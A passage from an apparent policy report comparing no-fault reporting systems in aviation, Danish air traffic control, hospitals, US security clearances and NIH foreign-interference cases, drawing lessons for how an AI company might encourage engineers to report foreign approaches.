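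John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the FAA, examined the cases the agency said it had lost. In about 28% of them, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed, and another 40% involved faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. The system's defenders conceded that some pilots abused the waiver but thought the information was worth it.

Many people in aviation also misunderstood the proposal. The president of the pilots' union said nobody would give detailed information and then let the FAA build a case on it, although under Bond's plan the FAA would never have seen the reports. Eisenbraun attributes much of the hostility to distrust of the FAA. Similarly, staff who already distrust their employer's security team will probably assume the worst about any change in the employer's promise.

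Bond eventually compromised by limiting the waiver to people who filed a report themselves and whom the FAA had not previously found in violation. The FAA could finish its investigation and record the violation even when it imposed no penalty. At the same time, the FAA wrote the ban on using NASA's reports for discipline into federal regulations, which made that protection harder to withdraw.

The narrower waiver did not stop people from reporting over the long run. NASA received about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and 94,302 in 2017. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026, and the total since 1976 exceeds 2.3 million. Growth in air travel and easier online filing probably explain part of the increase. According to AOPA's article, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, which means many people file without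 needing the waiver.

The FAA and NASA both say that NASA has never exposed a reporter's identity. That record would be hard for a new program to match, and it may explain why pilots accepted less forgiveness. NASA accepts that no one can know how many crashes the system has prevented, and the volume of reports does not measure this.

### Committees inside airlines

Airlines and other aviation companies also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which the company and the FAA can both see an employee's report. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of these programs at 262 operators. The programs protect employees by having a committee decide what to do about each report. The committee has one representative each for management, the FAA and the employees, who are usually represented by their union.

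Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what should happen next, such as training or counseling. Consensus means that every member can accept the decision, even if some would have preferred another. Senior managers are not supposed to overrule their representative, and the FAA warns that a program will fail if they do. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides.

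| Committee's decision | What the FAA may use against the employee | What the company may use for discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the report | Nothing, if the employee completes any corrective action | Nothing from the report |
| Exclude it for possible crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification | The whole report and any interviews | The whole report |
| Exclude it for another reason, such as reckless or intentional conduct | Basic facts, such as the date, flight number and apparent violation, as the start of its own investigation | Nothing from the report |

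The company may still discipline an employee using evidence that it obtained independently.

Even employees who report reckless conduct keep some protection, because neither the FAA nor the company can simply base a case against them on their own reports. An employer could offer similar protection when an engineer's disclosure falls outside its promise of protection, by agreeing to investigate from the client's name and the dates without using the engineer's statement as evidence.

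The committee may consider how long an employee waited to report an event, unless the report is the only evidence of it. The same rule makes sense for hidden foreign contacts, because a strict deadline would discourage the people whose information the company has no other way to get.

The committee can also invite a colleague named in someone else's report to submit their own report and receive the same consideration. Such a rule at Google might have helped the employee who scanned Linwei Ding's badge, if another employee had reported the scanning first.

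The FAA's rules do not protect intentional violations or events outside the scope of employment. An undeclared consultancy is usually both, so if an AI company copied these exclusions word for word, the engineer who most needed protection would not get it.

Another weakness is that any party may withdraw from a program at any time, for any reason. The union's ability to leave puts some pressure on management to behave well, but an employee cannot be sure that the program will exist next year.

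The experience of air traffic controllers complicates the case for an independent receiver. Before controllers had their own safety action program, NASA ran the only independent American program that received reports directly from them. Rosenkrans (2012) writes that controllers filed far more reports under the new program than before, and that NASA's officials found the reports more candid and detailed. Controllers seem to have been willing to report through a program closer to their work once it had credible rules.

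### Denmark's experience with confidentiality

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). Airlines complained, and the country's accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. Other changes could have contributed to the fall, but its timing suggests that people cared a great deal about who would read their reports.

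Parliament responded by unanimously passing a law that came into force in August 2001. It requires aviation staff to report safety problems and the authority to keep the reports confidential. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the main terms, drawing on an account by an official at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company. People who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline for the event, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Staff who fail to report can be fined, and revealing a reporter's identity is an offense.

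Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records an increase of more than 75% in reports about flight operations. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 69%, or roughly 2,500, concerned flight operations. If 2002 was typical, there had previously been at most about 1,400 flight operations reports a year. The total volume stayed high, averaging about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

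The law granted immunity but also made reporting compulsory, so some people may have reported to avoid a fine. The later rise in reports is therefore weaker evidence that immunity encourages reporting than the 1998 fall is that losing confidentiality discourages it.

In June 2003, the European Union adopted a directive that also called for mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. Denmark needed only slight changes to its rules to comply.

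Naviair limits who knows a reporter's name by keeping reports in a locked compartment that only safety investigators can open. The investigators may name the reporter to management in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the reporter's competence. The company can then retrain controllers, restrict their work or remove them from duty, but only for safety and never as punishment.

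An engineer whom an AI company moves off a sensitive project may still feel punished. Naviair aims to make any removal dignified and acceptable to the controller and their colleagues. For an engineer, this might mean equivalent work and a date for reviewing the decision.

### When a prosecutor steps in

Unlike Denmark's parliament, an employer cannot protect people from prosecution. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned a takeoff in poor visibility after seeing another aircraft. Three air traffic controllers faced prosecution in 2000 over the incident. FlightGlobal later cited the Dutch air traffic control agency's experience after the case as evidence that prosecutions lead people to keep quiet.

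Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, used the Schiphol incident to argue that such prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture. Moxon reports that Eurocontrol and the European Commission agreed that laws were needed to protect controllers. Dekker and Laursen describe confidential systems in which reports fell dramatically or stopped after court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had filed them.

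Most of these sources favor protecting staff, and none of them shows how many reports a particular prosecution prevented.

### Hospital staff and the fear of blame

Hospitals also depend on staff to report their own mistakes, and some health care organizations have copied NASA's system. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) collects surveys that ask hospital staff how their workplace responds to errors. Its 2024 results cover 284,036 people at 445 hospitals. Only 64% answered positively when asked whether leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes, supported them and emphasized learning, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*.

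More than 80% of the same staff said people in their hospital worked together as an effective team, and 80% said supervisors took safety suggestions and concerns seriously. Many people evidently trust their colleagues and managers in ordinary work but are less sure of them after an error. An AI company should therefore not assume that staff in a friendly workplace will believe a promise of forgiveness. It could ask them in an anonymous survey whether they do.

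The 64% figure combines fairness with learning and support, so not all of the remaining 36% said they feared punishment. Hospitals choose whether to submit their results, and those with a poor safety culture may be less likely to. AHRQ invited hospitals to submit newer surveys in June 2026, as HASC's *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026) announced.

### How a foreign approach differs from an honest mistake

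A pilot who climbs too high can retrain and return to work, and nobody is pressuring the pilot to do it again. An engineer who reports a threat may be threatened again the next day, so an employer that forgives the engineer must still decide whether to let them keep their access. Aviation programs face a similar decision mainly when a report raises doubts about someone's competence or health.

Pilots also expect other people to notice their mistakes. Bond told Congress that observers or third parties had filed six out of ten reports about human error. A pilot who knows that a controller was watching the radar has a reason to obtain a stamped strip. Often nobody else has seen the engineer's messages to a fake consultancy, so a waiver of punishment offers the engineer less. Economic models of self-reporting predict this weaker incentive when detection is unlikely.

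Anonymity is also harder to preserve, because a security team must know who an engineer is to help the engineer's parent or check whether files are missing. NASA can learn that a clearance is confusing without knowing which pilot misunderstood it. The security team can still remove the engineer's name before warning other staff about the consultancy, and keep it from the engineer's managers unless a written exception applies.

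Unlike a hazard such as bad weather, a foreign officer can also read the rules and adapt to them. If a company's promise excludes anyone who has accepted money, a recruiter could pay an engineer a small fee early and then point out that the engineer no longer qualifies. Written exclusions are still useful because staff need to know whether they are covered, but the exclusions should depend more on what an employee knowingly did for the foreign state than on facts a recruiter can easily arrange.

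The case for a receiver with no power to punish still holds despite these differences, because an engineer's fear of a security team resembles the pilots' fear of the FAA. An AI company could have an outside body receive reports first. The controllers' program suggests that a receiver closer to the workplace can also succeed if employees have a real say in the rules.

Shared decisions need more adjustment. A three-person committee can take weeks to agree on whether a pilot needs training, but a company cannot leave model weights exposed for that long. The security team could suspend access immediately, and a committee with a staff representative could then decide on any discipline and the length of the suspension.

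## Security-clearance decisions and intelligence-agency practice

Whenever someone with a security clearance reports a foreign contact or a threat, the US government must decide whether that person should keep access to classified information. Two directives that took effect in June 2017 govern this process. The Director of National Intelligence issued both as Security Executive Agent, the official responsible for clearance rules across the government. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) requires clearance holders to report such contacts and threats. SEAD 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), sets out how officials should weigh what they learn.

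Both directives apply to people with access to classified information and to people in sensitive positions, meaning government-related jobs whose holders could seriously harm national security even without seeing anything classified. Contractors and consultants can fall into either group. An engineer who works only on an AI company's own commercial models usually falls into neither, but one who also works on a classified project must follow the directives whatever the company has promised.

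### The duty to report

People with clearances must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, according to ODNI's briefing on SEAD 3. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals, in person or online, that involve affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information. Before a private trip abroad, they must submit an itinerary and get approval. People with Top Secret access must report more, including foreign bank accounts, foreign roommates and marriage.

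Employees with a clearance should report a reportable activity before they take part in it or, failing that, as soon as possible afterwards. An engineer with a clearance who exchanged friendly personal messages with a foreign client for several weeks would have to report the relationship even if the client seemed genuine.

Broad reporting rules are easy to break. Someone who never reported a foreign roommate and later receives a threat from abroad may have to admit the omission in order to report the threat. The duty to report can therefore give people something to hide, especially those with many foreign friends and relatives.

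Clearance holders must also report worrying behavior by others who hold clearances, such as unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse or an unwillingness to follow security rules. So an engineer who talks through an odd request with a cleared colleague before going to the security office cannot count on the colleague to keep it private.

### What counts in the reporter's favor

SEAD 4 has 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, personal conduct and outside activities. Each lists facts that might disqualify a person and mitigating conditions that might outweigh them. Five mitigating conditions matter most to someone who reports a foreign contact, pressure or a mistake.

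| Mitigating condition | Someone it could help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The person promptly followed the rules on reporting foreign contacts, requests or threats | An engineer who reports a suspicious offer on the day it arrives | A relative abroad may still expose the engineer to pressure |
| The person made a prompt, good-faith effort to correct an omission "before being confronted with the facts" | An engineer who left a foreign client off a form and then corrects it | It does not cover a correction made after investigators present the evidence |
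| The person took positive steps to reduce or remove a vulnerability to duress | An engineer who tells a spouse about an affair that a foreign officer has discovered | The engineer may have no way to protect a parent abroad |
| Someone pressured or coerced the person into a crime, and that pressure has ended | An engineer who handed over a file under a threat that no longer exists | The threat may continue |
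| The person broke a security rule inadvertently and reported it promptly, with no evidence of compromise and no pattern | An engineer who stores a protected file in the wrong place | It does not cover a deliberate disclosure |

None of these conditions gives the person immunity. Officials must consider all reliable information about the person, favorable and unfavorable, an approach the Security Executive Agent calls the "whole-person concept." They look at how serious and voluntary the conduct was, what motivated it and how likely it is to happen again. They must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. The directive assigns no weights to these considerations, so a person thinking of reporting cannot use them to predict the result.

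A report can supply evidence against the person who makes it. Signs that foreign representatives are trying to make someone more vulnerable to future pressure can be grounds for refusing a clearance, although the person may have done nothing except attract their interest. Admitting a crime also counts as evidence of criminal conduct, whether or not prosecutors have filed charges.

The condition on past coercion creates the most difficult problem. It helps someone whose danger has passed, but an engineer whose parent still lives under the threatening state's control can rarely show that it has. The condition is reasonable for security, since a person who gave in to a threat once might do so again, but it gives the least reassurance to an employee whom the security office urgently needs to hear from.

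### The engineer's case under the clearance rules

Suppose the engineer who wrote short opinions for an online consultancy had held a clearance. If the engineer had reported the first offer, the security office could have assessed the work before it began. If the office had found no conflict, that would have counted in the engineer's favor.

After answering two harmless questions for money, the engineer would have to explain the outside work, the failure to report it and the contact with the client. It would help to have ended the work as soon as the security office objected and to have come forward before an investigator asked. If the engineer had innocently misunderstood the reporting rules, the conduct would also look less serious than deliberate concealment.

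Answering the client's question about the unreleased model would put the engineer's clearance at much greater risk, even if the model had nothing to do with the classified project. SEAD 4 treats proprietary information as protected information, so officials could count the disclosure of a company's trade secrets against the engineer when deciding on access to classified information.

Once the client mentioned the engineer's parent, officials would have to judge whether the engineer might someday choose the parent's safety over the interests of the United States. Deep and longstanding ties to the United States could persuade them that the engineer would not. They would also consider the country involved, including whether it is known for targeting Americans for sensitive information. Two equally honest engineers could receive different decisions because their parents live in different countries.

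### Correcting the record in time

The condition on correcting omissions gives credit to people who come forward before investigators confront them, but an employee may not know how soon that could happen. Someone who plans to report on Monday could lose much of that credit if an investigator calls first.

Security questionnaires make the timing of disclosure more important. DCSA has replaced periodic reinvestigations of contractor staff with updated questionnaires every five years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026). The requirement applies at every clearance level, according to a separate ExecutiveGov article on the policy. An engineer who has not reported a foreign client can use the form to correct the record. If the form asks about such contacts and the engineer deliberately omits the client, they add a false statement to the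 original failure to report.

Under SEAD 4, an omission counts less heavily if advice from a lawyer or someone responsible for advising on security caused it or contributed significantly to it, and the person cooperated fully after learning what the rules required. An employer could adopt the same principle. If a security manager tells an engineer that a small consulting fee doesn't need reporting, the company should not later punish the engineer for failing to report it.

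### Outcomes short of losing a clearance

Officials have options between full access and none. If they think the problem is too minor to justify revocation, they can continue the clearance with a warning that another incident could lead to its loss. If they can reduce a more serious risk but not remove it, they can attach conditions, such as extra monitoring, restricted access, regular financial statements or counseling. They can also grant a waiver despite a substantial problem if the benefit of keeping the person clearly outweighs the security concern.

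These options matter because an employee who expects either full forgiveness or dismissal has a strong reason to keep quiet when forgiveness seems doubtful. A company could list the lesser measures it may take after a report and explain when each would apply. The engineer with the fake client might readily accept six months of extra monitoring.

Still, a company that imposed such measures after every report would soon teach its staff that reporting an approach is a bad career move.

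### How far the courts will go

SEAD 4 guarantees a person who loses a clearance at least the internal review that an earlier executive order provides. The Supreme Court had already limited outside review of clearance decisions.

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine facility after the Navy refused him a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The Supreme Court held that the board could review whether the Navy had in fact denied the clearance and whether it could feasibly have moved Egan to a job that did not require one, but not whether the denial was justified. The Court reasoned that predicting whether someone might compromise sensitive information takes expertise that an outside board lacks.

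This limit makes an informal assurance about a clearance very hard to rely on. If a security officer told an engineer that reporting a threat would not affect their clearance, and the agency then revoked it, they probably could not get a judge to enforce the promise, unlike Stolt-Nielsen.

There is a good argument for the rule in *Egan*. A judge who restored a clearance by mistake could expose secrets, and no later ruling could undo that. The government might also have to reveal intelligence sources to defend its decision. But the rule means that people who report depend mostly on officials' restraint for protection.

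### What agencies tell their staff

Official advice to employees concentrates on why and how to report. The ODNI briefing describes some ways a foreign service may target someone, such as meeting them at a conference through a stranger who shares their interests or questioning them at an airport. It says this can happen in friendly countries as well as hostile ones. An agency that knows an employee's travel plans can warn them about threats beforehand and help if something goes wrong.

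DCSA (2026) announced an awareness campaign for defense contractors in January 2026 with the slogan "Your Work is Their Target. Be the First Line of Defense." It urged companies to update their training to cover suspicious job applications and consultation requests, and to "empower" staff to report them. In June, MI5 announced a Five Eyes bulletin that gave similar advice.

Someone who has just received an odd message can easily act on this advice, but it is less useful to someone who answered the message months ago. The ODNI briefing promises attention and support, but it doesn't explain what will happen to the reporting employee's clearance, how long a suspension might last or who will learn about the report. An agency cannot promise a particular decision, but it could publish the usual steps and how long they take.

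### Research on why people stay quiet

The Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied spies and workplace reporting since the 1980s. Its director reviews research by the center and others in *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022). He concludes that in most insider incidents, someone in the organization had noticed worrying behavior and either failed to report it or saw others mishandle the report.

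Some people hesitate to report colleagues because they don't want to be snitches, fear retaliation, or worry that the colleague will lose their job. Others assume that someone else has already reported the problem. Many don't know what to report, whom to tell, or what will happen next. The ODNI briefing mentions the same confusion about procedure among coworkers of people later exposed as spies.

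This research concerns reports about other people, so it cannot show how many employees hide their own foreign contacts. Some of the same obstacles probably apply to self-reporting. An engineer may not know whether a consultancy's strange question is worth reporting, and may fear the consequences more because their own job is at risk. Shame may also be a greater obstacle than it is when reporting a colleague, where loyalty matters more.

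Lang recommends that organizations clearly define a reporting process with transparent outcomes, make reporting non-punitive, and remove the risks of disclosure. He also recommends training staff and testing whether they understand the process. These recommendations support a no-fault rule, but his article does not report an experiment in which an organization introduced one and measured what changed.

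PERSEREC's research on espionage gives another reason to encourage early reports. Of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War, all but one appear to have started their government jobs without intending to do harm. They developed money problems, grievances or divided loyalties later. Screening new employees could not have identified most of them, because they were not yet planning to spy. Spies are also hard to predict because they are so rare. Lang estimates that there is roughly one per 100,000 clearance holders.

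The same research shows why an organization cannot depend on people to report themselves. For many years, agencies reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and relied mainly on self-reports in between. Some convicted spies said they had seen the interval as an opportunity, and some increased their spying, intending to leave before the next investigation. Ongoing checks between reinvestigations offer some protection against such people.

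### Fear that outlasts the evidence

Mental health treatment is a useful comparison because many clearance holders fear they will lose their access if they seek help. Lang cites DCSA figures showing that officials deny or revoke a clearance solely because of a psychological issue for about five people in every 100,000. He warns that stigma can still lead people to avoid treatment or lie about it on security forms.

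The figure probably understates the risk for someone with a serious condition, because most of the 100,000 have no such condition and the figure excludes cases where officials had several concerns. Even so, it suggests that people may remain afraid when the danger is small. If an AI company publishes how many employees kept their jobs after reporting a foreign contact, the total alone may therefore not be enough to reassure others. The company could also describe the kinds of contact those employees reported, so that a nervous engineer can see whether any of the cases resembled their own.

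Managers may also misjudge how supportive they seem. Lang describes two national surveys of American workplaces in which more than 70% of employers thought they adequately supported their employees' mental health, but only 27% of their employees agreed. A security team that believes it treats people fairly could be equally wrong about how its staff see it.

Lang thinks a team that assesses worrying behavior should include specialists in human resources, security and psychology. The team should act quickly in urgent cases and clear people just as quickly when it finds no threat. Prompt clearance would matter a great deal to an engineer who reported a stranger at a conference, because a suspicion left on file for months could affect promotions or assignments long after the encounter.

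### Fewer reports and more incidents

Cleared contractors filed fewer suspicious-contact reports in fiscal 2025, after the number had grown in earlier years, but DCSA's analysts identified more incidents from them.

| Fiscal year | Suspicious-contact reports | Incidents in DCSA's annual report |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" |
| 2022 | More than 26,000 | Not available |
| 2024 | More than 32,000 | More than 2,700 |
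| 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 |

The 2021 figures come from HSToday, a homeland security news site, and the 2022 figure from GovConExec, a trade publication for government contractors. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* gives the same 2025 totals as ExecutiveGov.

About 8% of reports led to an identified incident in 2024, and about 13% did in 2025. At the 2024 rate, the 2025 reports would have produced fewer than 1,900 incidents instead of 2,900. The totals alone don't show whether the rate rose because contractors stopped reporting plainly harmless contacts, because foreign services made more serious attempts, or because DCSA's analysts became better at spotting them.

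The number of incidents also depends on the threshold analysts use. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that DCSA considered 3,000 to 4,000 of the 2024 reports serious, more than the 2,700 incidents in DCSA's annual report. Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* quotes a DCSA official who said the agency turned about 30,000 contacts a year into 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports of enemy activity. Because these counts vary so much, a rise of about 200 incidents is weak evidence that foreign activity increased.

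Contractors may also have become less diligent about reporting. GAO found that DCSA carried out less than 40% of its required inspections of contractor facilities and struggled with a small workforce and an inadequate computer system. Fewer inspections could mean fewer reminders to report, but GAO's finding does not establish that this caused the fall. The January 2026 awareness campaign came after fiscal 2025 ended, so it could not have affected these figures.

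The drop is even weaker evidence that employees became more afraid to report themselves. Email accounted for 30% of contacts in the 2025 data, academic résumés for 15% and web forms for 14%, according to ExecutiveGov. Employees who pass on an unwanted email or a suspicious résumé usually have nothing to confess. Reports like these could fall by thousands even if employees who had accepted money or received threats behaved no differently.

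Approaches to experts are closer to the invented engineer's experience. Foreign entities' requests for consultations or peer reviews and invitations to conferences accounted for 28% of incidents in the 2025 data. In the previous edition they made up 21%, and résumé submissions were more common. If both percentages refer to the published totals, the number rose from roughly 570 to 810. The increase could reflect more approaches, better reporting or a change in how analysts classified them. The figures don't show how many experts had answered before they reported.

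DCSA could make the figures much more useful by separating employees who ignored an approach from those who had replied, accepted money or shared information. A fall in reports from the second group would be a much clearer sign that people with something to admit were not coming forward.

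## What happened to scientists investigated over foreign affiliations

Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research at American universities and hospitals, has asked institutions about scientists who may have hidden foreign jobs, grants or companies. It publishes figures on those who did have something to admit, including how many lost their posts. Most had a prior contact that an AI engineer might also have, such as a position at a Chinese university or a place in a talent program.

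NIH began contacting institutions in July 2018. That November, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Under the initiative, the department prosecuted at least 150 people in 77 cases, according to AAJA Voices. About two dozen of them were academic scientists, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022). The National Science Foundation, which funds research outside medicine, suspended 24 grants and terminated 16 over foreign affiliations between 2019 and October 2023, The Daily Northwestern (2025) reports.

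### NIH's figures

*Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 12 June 2026, NIH had received allegations about 721 scientists and had contacted institutions in 273 cases. The table divides the 273 cases by who first raised the concern, with percentages recalculated for each group.

| | All cases | Found by NIH | Reported by the institution | Referred by the FBI |
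|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 273 | 135 | 85 | 53 |
| At least one serious violation, such as a hidden grant | 236 (86%) | 110 (81%) | 75 (88%) | 51 (96%) |
| Scientist resigned or lost the job | 122 (45%) | 47 (35%) | 46 (54%) | 29 (55%) |
| Institution excluded the scientist from NIH grants without ending the job | 57 (21%) | 37 (27%) | 13 (15%) | 7 (13%) |
| Review still open | 26 (10%) | 12 (9%) | 12 (14%) | 2 (4%) |

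NIH found an undisclosed affiliation, a serious violation, or both in all but 10 of the cases it investigated, but these were the cases that worried it most. Valdez (2025), in *NIH Testimony on Research Security and Foreign Interference*, told Congress that NIH closes most allegations without contacting the institution. The share of investigated scientists who left their jobs, 45%, is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary scientist with an undeclared foreign tie should expect.

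NIH's label for the third group, "self-disclosure," is misleading. *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021), an earlier summary, describes these cases as "self-disclosure from institutions." A university may have learned about the foreign tie from the scientist, but it may also have heard from a colleague or searched the scientist's email. So although 54% of these scientists left their jobs, compared with 35% of those whom NIH found by itself, the figures don't establish that confession is dangerous.

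NIH's data cannot be used to estimate how scientists who disclosed their ties fared compared with those who concealed them, because the tables don't record what the scientists told their employers or when. They also leave out anyone who corrected a form without prompting an allegation. The comparison between institutions and NIH is unreliable too, because a university may wait to contact NIH until it has finished its own inquiry and decided to dismiss someone. Valdez and colleagues report that one-fifth of "these" cases came from a single employer, the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, but it is unclear whether they mean all the cases that institutions reported or only those involving white scientists.

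Institutions themselves reported about 13% of the cases in which NIH contacted an institution in 2018 and 2019, and about 57% of those since. Their share grew because NIH and the FBI were raising far fewer cases. Institutions reported 20 cases in the first year and a half and 65 in the next six and a half years, so their yearly average fell slightly. Valdez gave Congress a more encouraging explanation, that the shift probably reflected better awareness of the rules and better compliance.

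Bell (2026), in *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability*, explains that a 2021 law shields a university from enforcement if it told its researchers about the disclosure rules and did not know that a researcher had broken them. Once a scientist confesses, the university knows about the violation and can protect itself by telling the agency and distancing itself from the scientist. A promise to forgive the scientist therefore conflicts with the university's legal interests.

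### Who disclosed what, and when

None of the best-known cases clearly involves a scientist who told their employer everything before an inquiry began or answered fully when first asked. Such scientists may well exist, since cases that end quietly rarely become public.

Some scientists disclosed only part of their foreign affiliations. Lauer describes four scenarios based on real cases, without details that could identify anyone. In one, a scientist told his American medical school that he was giving a few lectures at a foreign university. In fact, he had a six-month contract there, a working laboratory and more than $500,000 a year in research support, and he had obtained foreign funding for a project that NIH was already funding. The school took unspecified action over his employment and refunded more than $1 million to NIH.

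In another of Lauer's examples, a scientist with a full-time contract under a foreign talent program told his medical school, when asked, that the award was "just an honor, nothing more." The school then found his signed contract, which came with $1 million to start a laboratory and a salary of more than $100,000, but he kept denying it. Lauer chose these examples to explain NIH's concerns, and all four scientists misled someone, so the examples cannot show how NIH or a university would treat a scientist who was candid.

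In the most famous denial, Charles Lieber, who had chaired Harvard's chemistry department, said when specifically asked that he had not taken part in a Chinese talent program. He was later convicted of making false statements and of tax offenses. His research group had received more than $15 million from NIH and the Defense Department, according to the criminal complaint summarized in WilmerHale's *The China Initiative Heads to School* (2020). Yet Times Higher Education's *MIT funds defence of scientist accused of undisclosed China ties* (2021) notes that he had publicized his work in China in presentations.

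Yeh's *DOJ scraps the China Initiative* quotes the defense lawyer Peter Zeidenberg as saying, "The reason people like Lieber lie is because they are afraid." Zeidenberg had represented about a dozen researchers under investigation, so he was sympathetic to them but also knew how they behaved. If he is right, some scientists turned a disclosure problem into a crime by lying within minutes of first being questioned. An employer could reduce this risk by giving a surprised employee a day to consult a lawyer before answering.

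NIH's reports also list the convictions of Song-Guo Zheng of Ohio State University and Xiao-Jiang Li of Emory University. Zheng had undisclosed foreign positions and shares in foreign companies. Lauer says that if NIH had known, it would have refused his grants or taken other steps to protect them. The reports don't describe what Li told Emory about his work in China, so his conviction doesn't show how the university treated disclosure.

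In three other prosecutions, the dispute was partly about whether the scientist had broken a disclosure rule that mattered. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 over Chinese ties he had left off a 2017 application to the Department of Energy. They dropped the case a year later, by which time his research group had fallen apart. *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* (Ambrose, 2022) reports that statements by an Energy Department official led to the dismissal. Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved* reports that prosecutors acknowledged Chen had not been obliged to disclose the affiliations.

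Anming Hu was acquitted of charges that he hid a Chinese affiliation while working on NASA grants. According to Bell, Hu was acquitted on the false-statement charge because he had submitted the disclosure form more than two years before the grant application and prosecutors had not proved that he knew the form was false. PBS reported that his university later offered to reinstate him.

The case of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, took longer. A jury convicted him on four counts, but a judge threw out three of them in September 2022, according to The Scientist's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*. An appeals court overturned the fourth conviction, two to one. The majority reasoned that the disclosure violation came after the agencies had awarded his grants, so it could not have influenced their decisions.

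Tao's lawyers also claimed that the FBI first heard about him from a visiting scholar who was trying to extort him. The alleged extortionist was not a foreign intelligence officer, but the defense's account shows how an awkward foreign tie can give someone power over a researcher even when courts eventually find no crime.

Bell lists eleven prominent prosecutions over disclosure, including those of Lieber, Chen, Hu and Tao. Six ended in conviction, two in acquittal and two in dismissal, and one was still pending in May 2026. The list is a selection of well-known cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often such prosecutions failed, but enough failed to worry scientists who thought they had done nothing wrong. Arnold & Porter (2022), a law firm, counted ten dismissed China Initiative cases by January 2022.

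Employers differed greatly in how they treated the accused. MIT paid for Chen's defense and publicly disputed the government's claim that he had received $19 million from a Chinese university, saying the money had gone to MIT. Lieber sued Harvard to try to make it pay his legal costs. An AI company could promise in advance to pay for an employee's lawyer.

### Fear and lost research

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 and published the study in PNAS in 2023. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

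The survey asked the 445 researchers who planned to avoid federal grants why. The most common reason was fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, which 84% reported, while 66% worried that collaborating with Chinese researchers would bring suspicion. A trustworthy way to correct old forms could have helped many of these researchers.

The survey was voluntary, and Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people may have been more likely to respond and that respondents may have exaggerated the harm. Two similar surveys gave broadly consistent results, but they may have had similar biases. The survey is good evidence that fear was widespread, though the true percentages may be lower.

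*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared how the published output of two groups of life scientists in the United States changed after NIH began its inquiries. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014. The second was 78,086 scientists who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries.

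Jia and colleagues estimated that scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1% fewer papers in medicine and the life sciences than they otherwise would have, and that citations of their work in those fields were 10.1% lower. The estimates adjust for differences in ethnicity and earlier productivity. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese collaboration. This is evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, that pandemic restrictions in China disrupted these partnerships more than others.

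The scientists in NIH's 273 cases would make up less than 1% of the group with Chinese collaborators even if all of them belonged to it, too few to account for most of the fall in citations. In interviews with 12 scientists, Jia and colleagues heard about lost NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start new joint projects. Scientists who had not been accused of anything seem to have changed their behavior. At an AI company, a harsh response to one engineer's old grant could similarly affect many colleagues who have nothing to disclose.

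NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, eventually acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*. This does not show that the inquiries were unnecessary. NIH found serious violations in most of the cases it pursued, and by June 2026 the government had recovered or secured agreements to recover about $39.6 million in 55 of those cases.

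### The amnesty proposal of 2021

In January 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department was considering an amnesty for academics who disclosed past foreign funding. Senior officials had discussed the idea for months and circulated a draft. One of them was John Demers, the Trump appointee who ran the China Initiative, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP warns DOJ not to provide 'amnesty' to researchers*. The amnesty was meant to reveal how much foreign money was supporting American research and let FBI agents concentrate on the people they considered most dangerous.

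The officials running the prosecutions were arguing for forgiveness on security grounds. The press accounts do not specify whether the draft covered people who had lied to investigators, how long scientists would have had to come forward, or whether universities could still dismiss them.

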